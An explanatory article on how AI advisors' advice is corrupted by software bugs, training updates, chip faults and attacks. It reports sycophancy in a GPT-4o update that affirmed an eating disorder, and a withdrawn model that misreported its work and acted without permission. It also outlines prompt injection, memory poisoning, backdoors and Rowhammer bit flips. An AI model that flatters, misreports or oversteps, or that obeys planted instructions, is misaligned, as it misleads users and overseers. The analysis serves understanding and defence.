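# How an AI Advisor's Advice Can Be Corrupted by Malfunction, Attack or Wear

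## What does it mean for an AI advisor's advice to be corrupted?

In late August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, deployed a faulty setting to some of the servers that run them. For about a week, a few people who asked a question in English might have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company attributed the problem to its infrastructure alone.

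An *AI advisor* is an AI system that makes recommendations which a person decides whether to follow. Examples include medical chatbots, financial assistants and the decision-support tools that doctors consult. Bad advice does harm only when a person acts on it, and that person could in principle have noticed the problem. An advisor's advice is corrupted when it stops being what the makers intended because a part failed, someone interfered, or the advisor or its surroundings changed over time.

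Corruption destroys an AI advisor's *integrity*. An advisor has integrity when neither a fault nor anyone without authority has changed the system or its outputs. Definitions vary on whether accidental changes count. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on securing advanced models, defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", a definition written with attackers in mind. The glossary entry *integrity* from NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than twenty wordings. Most concern unauthorised change, but one, from an older Defense Department standard, covers "accidental or malicious alteration". The broader sense suits an advisor better, since a wrong dose is just as dangerous to a patient when it is an accident. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard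 reference on how computer systems fail, also defines integrity broadly, as the "absence of improper system alterations".

*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) sets out the three classic aims of computer security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it, and it fails if a chatbot leaks your question about your health. Availability means that the system works when somebody needs it, and you will notice if the chatbot is down. If integrity fails, you may still get an answer, and it may look like all the others. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages directly cost companies revenue, so the market takes care of availability, and model theft, a failure of confidentiality,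 has at least prompted a framework for defending against it.

We can only say that an advisor's advice has changed if we know what it changed from. The *reference behaviour* of an advisor is the set of answers it would give if every part worked the way its maker tested and approved. Anthropic applies a practical version of this standard to its own servers. It runs Claude on three makes of chip and aims for answers of the same quality on all of them.

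### From training data to screen

Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether her mother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The correct answer is no, not without asking a doctor or pharmacist, because taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Long before the user types anything, a developer has trained the model on a huge body of text, and most of what it can produce about warfarin comes from that text. Banerjee and Aarne stress that programmers write the rules of ordinary software, whereas a model learns patterns from its data. A falsehood planted in that data therefore becomes part of the model's learned behaviour, and there is no line of code for a security tool to flag. Planting such material is called *data poisoning*. Training produces the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output.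 They are stored in memory like any other data, so a *bit flip*, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, can change one of them.

When the question arrives, the software puts other text around it. It adds a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user speaks (here, perhaps, to ask what else the patient takes). It may also add retrieved documents, such as a page on drug interactions or the mother's own medical records. OpenAI now offers a space for medical records in ChatGPT, CBS News reported in July 2026 (*ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). The software may also add a stored memory, here a note from a conversation in March that the mother is on warfarin.

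All of this reaches the model as text, and Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that many AI systems do not reliably tell data from instructions. A sentence on a web page can therefore work as a command, which is called *prompt injection*. *Memory poisoning* means planting a false fact or an instruction in what an assistant stores between conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that such a note can become "silently authoritative", meaning that the system reuses it as if it were legitimate knowledge long after the conversation that produced it has ended.

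The serving software sends the request to a machine and picks the words of the answer from the probabilities the model computes. The arithmetic runs on chips, and a large model needs many at once (Anthropic splits its own across tens of chips or more). An app then displays the answer. The app is part of the system too, since Avižienis and colleagues define a service as the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. If the app cut the answer off after "Ibuprofen often helps a sore knee", it would corrupt the advice even if every earlier step had worked correctly.

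A fault along this path may never affect the advice the woman receives. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the *fault*, the cause, from the *error*, the incorrect part of the system's state, and the *failure*, the wrong result the user receives. A flipped bit in a weight that has little effect on answers about warfarin is an error that never becomes a failure. A *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, can stay inactive while every answer is correct. In both cases the system has lost its integrity but the advice is still sound, so good answers alone cannot show that a system is intact.

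### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It does not compose an answer and then print it. From the question and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. For an input $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is

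$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it. If the answer about ibuprofen opens with "Yes", that "Yes" becomes part of the input for every later token, and the most likely continuation is a list of reasons why it is fine.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the British head of state. If it first writes that the year is 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. Bigelow and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3.5, now an old model, by going back to each token of an answer, swapping in likely alternatives and letting the model finish the answer many times. On one quiz question, the correct actress stayed the most probable answer up to token 34, after which the model settled on a wrong one.

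More recently, in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models factual questions and supplied the first token of the right answer. When the answer was longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the mistakes, depending on the model, though partly because the first token gives away some of the answer. The opposite test is more relevant to corruption. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible wrong one also did so in checks on one model family.

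It is less clear how far the damage spreads. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the model's inability to take back an early slip as a structural weakness, since the slip may then affect the rest of its reasoning. The paper measures a slip as the gap in log-probability between the model's most likely token and the token drawn, so the gap is zero when the system draws the top token. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs sometimes dropped the top token from consideration, which forces a gap however good the weights are. Yet Anthropic also reports that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Both can be true, because a model cannot erase a token but can write a later sentence that corrects it. I would not take much comfort from the recovery, though, because it is part of the reason Anthropic's tests missed the fault.

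### Three causes, and what the person sees

*Malfunction* is an unintended failure of software or hardware. *Attack* is deliberate interference by someone without the authority to make the change. *Wear* happens over time, as chips age, a document library goes out of date, or medical guidance changes while the model's weights stay the same. *Drift* is the general word for such change, whether in the inputs, the right answers or the system's behaviour.

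The symptom often does not reveal the cause. A bit can flip because of a cosmic ray, because a memory cell has deteriorated, or, in an example from Avižienis and colleagues, because somebody heated the memory with a hairdryer to get past a security check. The repair depends on the cause, since a new memory chip fixes the deteriorated cell but does not stop an attacker from heating the new chip.

Advice that has become wrong over time counts as corrupted by wear, though it fits the idea of reference behaviour slightly less well. If the guidance on warfarin changes and the model keeps giving the old version, the model hasn't changed and its advice still matches what its maker approved. The advice is still corrupted because the maker approved it as correct at the time, and the new guidance has made it wrong.

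For the woman using the pharmacy chatbot, whether the corruption is visible or silent matters more than its cause. If she finds Thai in the middle of the answer, she asks again or rings the pharmacy, but after a fluent "yes, that's fine" she hands her mother the ibuprofen. (Corruption is visible if readers can see it, even when the system gives no warning, as with the Thai greeting.) Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems are silent, "plausible rather than spectacular", but their perspective paper does not estimate how common such failures are.

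Corruption can also be general or targeted. If it makes the chatbot worse at everything, she has many chances to notice before she asks about warfarin. Targeted corruption changes the answers on a single subject, and the good answers on other subjects give her reason to trust the bad one. In February 2026 Microsoft described companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to try to make a visitor's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Its researchers counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. An assistant that remembered one of these instructions could still be right about bleeding risks and then steer her to one company's painkiller.

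Corruption can also be temporary or lasting. If a fault spoiled one answer, the user can get a correct one by asking again the next day. A planted memory, as Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* explains, comes back in later conversations on unrelated subjects, and the user may never learn that the memory has changed. When she asks again, she gets the same wrong answer and reasonably takes it as confirmation.

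### Corruption and ordinary error

Sound models also give bad advice, often enough to matter. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases from real consultations in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with these systems. Following their recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the chatbot's failure to mention bleeding is no evidence of corruption.

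Suppose an advisor gives severely harmful advice in 10% of cases when it is sound and in 12% after a fault. If the fault only adds errors, 10 of every 12 harmful answers would have happened anyway. Someone who sees only one of the 12 can't tell whether the fault caused it. Telling them apart requires a comparison with the reference behaviour, which is a spread of answers to each question, some of them bad, because the software draws tokens at random. That spread is also wide. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the right advice, every model did worse. Anthropic had the same difficulty telling a fault from normal variation in 2025, when it could not at first distinguish users' complaints from normal feedback.

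Good advice can also count as corrupted under this comparison. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant recommend a particular bank, someone without authority has changed the recommendation, even if the bank is a decent choice.

Some cases are borderline. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that models given a clinician's reasoning that included harmful suggestions repeated some of them, at rates that differed markedly between models. I would call this ordinary error if the clinician was sincerely mistaken, since the advisor worked as approved on the input it got. It is an attack if an outsider slipped the same words into the notes, even though the advice might be identical.

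The hardest case is when the approved behaviour was itself bad. A firm might tell its financial assistant, in a system prompt that management approved, to favour the firm's own expensive funds. Every part then works as approved, and the customer loses money. Avižienis and colleagues call this a *specification fault*, in which the system does what its description requires but the description is wrong. People may recognise the fault only from its consequences. The lawsuit reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* makes a complaint of this general kind. It objects to the product as OpenAI offered it, accusing the company of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users.

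A specification fault is not corruption, however much harm it does. Every comparison with the approved version would show no difference, and restoring the advisor to its reference behaviour would leave the bad advice in place. To fix the fault, the maker has to change what it approves.

However, the maker's approval has to be informed. If someone poisoned the training data before the tests, the maker may have approved a model with a backdoor. The running weights would match the approved weights exactly, but the behaviour the trigger sets off would still be corruption, because the maker never saw it or agreed to it. The same is true of a hidden loyalty that an insider, even an employee, builds in without authority.

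## How can a software fault or a bad update change the advice?

Three bugs overlapped on Anthropic's servers in August and September 2025, including a faulty setting that put Thai greetings into English answers. All three were in the software that runs the model, so users got worse answers even though the model's weights were sound.

### Wrong servers and improbable words

The first bug began on 5 August. Anthropic was setting up servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary, shorter requests there. According to Anthropic, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes incoming work among machines, and unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst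 hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The company does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

The bug affected some users much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that handled one request would probably handle the follow-ups too. A user who doubted an answer from the wrong server and asked about it in the same conversation would therefore probably get another reply from that server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

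The second bug was the faulty setting, introduced to make the servers run faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Besides the Thai, some users saw Chinese characters or computer code with obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to the company's release process. This check can catch stray Thai in an English answer, but it would miss an out-of-place English word or a wrong number in a dose.

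### How the most probable word went missing

The third bug affected *sampling*, the random draw that picks each token. In the simplest form of sampling, a token with probability 0.9 comes up nine times in ten. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

A model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and the very improbable ones add up, so an unfiltered draw would now and then produce nonsense. Developers use two common filters against this. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and discards the rest. *Top-p* keeps as many tokens as it takes to reach a total probability of $p$. If we list the tokens from most to least probable, with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, top-p keeps the first $m$, where $m$ is the smallest number for which

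$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ge p.$$

The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. Anthropic typically sets $p$ to 0.99 or 0.999.

To apply either filter, the software first has to find the most probable tokens. Claude is spread over many chips, and sorting numbers held on different chips is slow, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate version of top-k. Its engineers accepted some inaccuracy because they expected the mistakes to affect the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter, but the bug made the software lose the most probable token.

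An invented example shows what this could do to advice. Someone asks whether two drugs can be combined, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and all other tokens together 0.04. If the software loses "No" and rescales the rest, then

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.04} = 0.60.$$

The answer now opens with "Yes" 60% of the time, up from 6%. At temperature zero, it would open with "Yes" every time. Making the model more confident of the danger would not help. If "No" had a probability of 0.99, "Yes" 0.006 and all other tokens together 0.004, losing "No" would still put "Yes" at 60%, because the result depends only on the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

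The real bug had been hidden since at least December 2024. That month Anthropic's engineers noticed that at temperature zero the most probable token sometimes disappeared. They put in a workaround, and later traced the problem to rounding. The model computes its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Two steps could then disagree about which token was on top. (To take invented numbers again, 0.4512 and 0.4508 round to the same value in the 16-bit format, while at 32 bits the first is clearly larger.)

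In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code so that the steps agreed. They then removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. However, the workaround had also been masking a separate, undiscovered bug in the approximate top-k. Without the workaround, the approximation sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The bug appeared only with some models and some batch sizes. A batch is the group of requests that a machine processes together, so in principle, whether you got the right answer could depend on how many other people were asking questions at that moment. It also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on one model, Haiku 3.5, and also reversed the change on two others, including Sonnet 4, where it could not reproduce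 the fault. The company fixed the problem by switching to an exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic reports that the three bugs degraded answers but mentions no injuries. The drug example shows how a dropped token can change an answer, and there is no record of this happening to a patient.

### Why the tests did not find the bugs

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system by hand, and releases the change to a small group first. These checks did not catch the bugs. The company mainly blames noisy evaluations, whose scores varied too much by chance for a small drop to stand out.

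The invented example gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose the dropped-token bug affects 1% of answers to the drug question. The share of answers opening with "Yes" then rises from 6% to

$$0.99 \times 6\% + 0.01 \times 60\% = 6.54\%.$$

A tester would need a very large sample to tell 6.54% from 6%, even though an affected answer is ten times as likely to be "Yes".

Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes made the bugs even harder to notice. If a test scores only the conclusion, a model that opens with "Yes" and corrects itself two sentences later gets full marks, even though a person in a hurry may read only the first line.

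Users complained, but each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so their reports pointed to no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Its engineers often could not examine the bad answers because privacy rules limit when they may read a conversation, especially one the user has not reported. Most users of a medical chatbot would want to keep those rules, even though they make faults harder to diagnose.

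Anthropic also had reason to be sceptical at first, because complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, as the software blogger Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. OpenAI had a less clear-cut case that autumn with its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team spent a week investigating such complaints and found several small faults but no single large one. One was a sampling bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Another was a loss of accuracy in long conversations. When the context window is nearly full, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary, and its accuracy falls with each round of summarising. An advisor that uses the same method could leave a patient's allergy out of the summary.

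In July 2026 an incompatible configuration update caused a fault in ChatGPT that everyone could see. It disrupted the service for two periods of under an hour each, and the service had recovered within about three hours of the first error, according to a status report by OpenAI (2026). Anthropic's routing bug was less visible and lasted a month before the company deployed a fix. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices from Anthropic, listed the affected models and dates on 9 September, five weeks after that bug began. Someone who had asked Sonnet 4 about a medicine in August could learn from the notice that the answer might have been bad, but had no way to tell whether it was.

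### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

An update can also make an advisor's advice worse in ways its maker didn't intend. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model agreed with users too much. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval.

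OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals (is the answer correct, is it safe, do users like it), and training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behaviour.

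The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 0.3 times the weight of the primary one, the frank answer comes out 0.4 points ahead. At 0.6 times the weight, the flattering answer comes out 0.2 points ahead, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal has not changed. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that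 together they may have made the model more flattering.

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call". It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The trial with users was a particularly poor check for sycophancy, because people tend to like a model that flatters them.

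OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The most alarming examples come from people testing it. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits the exchange to Bloomberg. In another experiment, ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. These tests show what the model would say to someone who was ill, but not how many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users were ill and got such answers.

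OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

It is debatable whether the flattery counts as corruption, since OpenAI approved the update. But the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and it had not tested for it, so its approval was uninformed and the flattery was a malfunction. The testers' unease makes this a little less clear. If they had named the problem and OpenAI had released the model anyway, the flattery would have been closer to a specification fault.

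Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when other measurements looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

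A reward signal can also change a model's behaviour outside the setting in which developers apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal for training it happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's answers then went into the training data for later models, which reinforced the habit.

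OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Staff noticed the references to goblins when they tested that model in Codex, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them. These references were harmless and easy to count. If a reward for sounding reassuring spread from a companionship feature into medical answers in the same way, staff would have no single odd word to search for.

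### Changes to the product around the model

Changes to the product built around a model can make its output worse even when the model's weights and the servers that run it are unchanged. Users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms differed widely depending on when people used it and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company's API, through which other developers use the model directly, was unaffected, so anyone testing Claude through it would have found nothing wrong. Claude Code is a programming tool, but similar changes could affect a medical or financial advisor, which also has a product built around its model.

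On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Users said they would rather wait for better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. This was a poor decision rather than corruption, because the product worked as Anthropic had approved and displayed a message explaining the change.

The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can use it at later steps. To save time and money, engineers decided to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but the bug made the software clear it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. If a medical chatbot had this bug and a patient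 came back to it after more than an hour, her list of medicines would still be in the conversation, but the chatbot's reasoning about why two of them clash would be gone. It would have to work that out again, or it would miss the clash.

The faulty code got past human reviewers, automated reviews, several kinds of test and staff who used the product themselves. It affected only sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

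In the third change, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the release, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop on one of the evaluations. They withdrew the instruction after four days.

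A length limit could do more damage in medical advice than in programming, because a warning about bleeding is easy to leave out of a short answer. A developer who checked only whether the remaining sentences were true would miss the omission.

Anthropic states in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. In November 2026, after users accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects, an Anthropic employee denied that the company had trained it to do so. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that for two days in June the company had applied safeguards to some AI research without showing users that they were active. A user who gets a worse answer because of a hidden safeguard will have trouble telling whether a bug caused it.

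## What do faulty, ageing or attacked chips do to the answers?

Even software without bugs gives wrong answers if the chip that runs it miscalculates. A failing chip often crashes the program or logs an error, and engineers can then replace the chip. In *silent data corruption*, the hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The software continues with the wrong number, and the pharmacy chatbot may tell the woman that her mother can take ibuprofen with warfarin.

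### Where silent errors come from

A high-energy particle can strike a chip and flip a bit. The chip is undamaged, and the same calculation comes out right the next time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent errors from such one-off faults as comparatively rare on the ground, though they would matter more in proposed space-based data centres.

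Other faults recur because the chip left the factory with a defect or has degraded with use. Such a fault may spoil a calculation every time, or only when the chip is hot or busy, in which case it is hard to reproduce.

Ageing does much of its damage by slowing down a chip's signals. Each signal has to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock, and one that arrives late leaves a wrong value behind. Electrical noise and small differences between chips also slow signals down. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, point out that designers can prevent these errors by running the chip at a higher voltage than it needs, but this uses more energy. An ageing chip with little extra voltage can start making mistakes even though no part of it has broken.

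A fault during training can permanently change the model. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a very small language model while corrupting some of its multiplications, far more often than a real chip would. For most of the bits they flipped, the model's test results stayed normal, but in every run the final weights differed from those of a fault-free run. The changed weights are not necessarily worse, but if they were worse in some narrow way, the maker might approve the model without knowing, as can happen with poisoned training data.

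### One bit in one weight

How much damage a flipped bit does depends largely on its position. Many models store their weights in a format called float16, which uses 16 bits for each number: one for the sign $s$, five for the exponent $e$ and ten for the fraction $f$. For ordinary values, the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

The weight 0.5 has $s = 0$, $e = 14$ (01110 in binary) and $f = 0$. A single flip can turn it into any of these:

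| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50049 |

The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, and most weights in a language model are much closer to 0 than that.

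Bfloat16, another common format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Some operators compress the weights into 8-bit whole numbers, which stay between −128 and 127 whichever bits flip.

A single huge number can affect the whole model because of a step called normalisation. At many points in its calculation, the model divides a long list of numbers by a measure of their typical size. Suppose the list has 3,072 entries, most of them around 1, and a fault turns one entry into 32,768. The divisor becomes about 590, and the entries that were around 1 shrink to about 0.002. Xie and colleagues found this pattern when they injected errors into two older language models. Errors just before a normalisation step did much more harm than errors elsewhere, which tended to stay local.

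### One fault in a language model

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how a single fault affects a model's answers. They tested three open models, with between about 4 and 8.5 billion weights, on 13 sets of questions, including multiple-choice reasoning, mathematics and programming. They ran ten trials for every question, and in each trial software flipped one random bit in either a stored weight or an intermediate result. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain any change in the answers.

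Averaged over the three models, the largest loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was 4.25 percentage points, on a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. On tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the largest loss was 5.01 points, on writing short programs, where accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%.

Faults did the most harm when they occurred while the model was reading the question or producing its first token. This is almost bound to happen on multiple-choice questions, since the first token is the answer and a later fault can't change it. In longer answers, early faults were also harder to recover from than later ones, because every later token builds on the early ones. Xie and colleagues likewise found faults during reading more harmful. A model stores the results of its calculations on the question and reuses them for each new token, so damage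 to them affects the whole answer.

A late fault can still hit a critical word. Huang and colleagues took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Faults at most positions did no harm, but at two positions they reduced accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers think these were probably tokens such as the numbers in a calculation, rather than words like "the". In medical advice, the number of milligrams would be such a token.

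The damage is also more uneven than the averages suggest. When the fault hit the top exponent bit, one model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 84% to 62.8%, but it stayed above 80% for every other bit position. A random flip has a one-in-sixteen chance of hitting the top exponent bit, so if flips elsewhere did no harm, the average loss would be about 1.3 points. That is almost exactly the average loss Huang and colleagues measured for comparable faults in that model. The loss therefore probably comes from rare faults that do a great deal of damage to the advice, while a typical fault has no effect.

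Some faults caused visible symptoms. One of the models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes switched from English to Chinese, much as Anthropic's faulty setting put Thai into English answers.

The two studies differ on which layers of a model are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found that the early and middle layers tolerated most errors and that accuracy dropped when the fault was in the last three or four layers. Xie and colleagues found the early layers slightly more vulnerable, but they used older models and injected many errors at once, which may explain the difference. Both studies found the same weak component within a layer, the one that converts a long list of numbers back into a shorter one. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to this conversion, which concentrates errors, while Xie and colleagues attribute it to the normalisation that follows.

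### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues put a fault into every trial, so a five-point loss in accuracy is the effect of a fault that has already happened. If such a fault occurred in one answer in a million, a five-point loss would mean one extra wrong answer in 20 million. The tests by Wu and colleagues showed that systems without faults make mistakes far more often than that.

Companies have published some counts of silent data corruption during training, when thousands of chips work on one model for weeks. Altenbernd and colleagues report that it disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks, and that Meta had six incidents in a 54-day run. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, report that when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the kind of chip that runs most AI models), silent data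 corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions. If all 16,000 ran for the full 54 days, six incidents come to one per 144,000 chip-days, or roughly one every 400 years for a single chip. At that rate, a clinic with one server would probably never have an incident, while an operator with 100,000 chips would have one about every day and a half.

The true rate must be higher, because these counts include only errors that somebody noticed. Engineers training a model watch a running measure of its error, which can jump when a chip miscalculates, but there is no such measure when a chatbot answers questions about ibuprofen. One incident may also represent many wrong results, since a defective chip keeps miscalculating until somebody takes it out of service.

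Defective chips also produce different errors from the single random bit flips used in most experiments. Tung and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, simulated permanent defects in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU for more than three million simulator hours. About half of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were infinities or invalid values that software can easily spot. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one flipped bit.

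It is hard to say whether this makes real defects milder or worse than the faults Huang and colleagues injected. The exponent bits, which do the most damage, flipped least often in NVIDIA's simulation. But a defect in the circuits that schedule the work often spoiled between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, far more than one number. Tung and colleagues ran small test programs on their simulated chip, not language models, so the effect on an advisor's answers is a guess.

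### Flipping bits on purpose

An attacker can also flip bits without touching the hardware, using a weakness called *Rowhammer*. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row also drains a little charge from the rows next to it. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never has to access the neighbouring row, which may hold another customer's data.

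Researchers had known for about a decade that Rowhammer works on ordinary computer memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that it also works on the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. They spent about 30 hours on each of four sections of its memory and found eight bits they could flip.

They then tried four of these bits on five image-recognition models with float16 weights. Two of the bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and flipping either one ruined the accuracy of all five models. The best model's accuracy fell from 80% to below 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two bits lined up with the fraction, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These were physical flips in a real card, and their effects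 match the arithmetic for the weight 0.5.

The damage figures are worst cases, because the researchers made up to 50 attempts, each with a different weight over the weak cell, and reported the one that did the most harm. But when the weak bit lined up with the top of the exponent, eight attempts were enough, on average, to wipe out nearly all of a model's accuracy.

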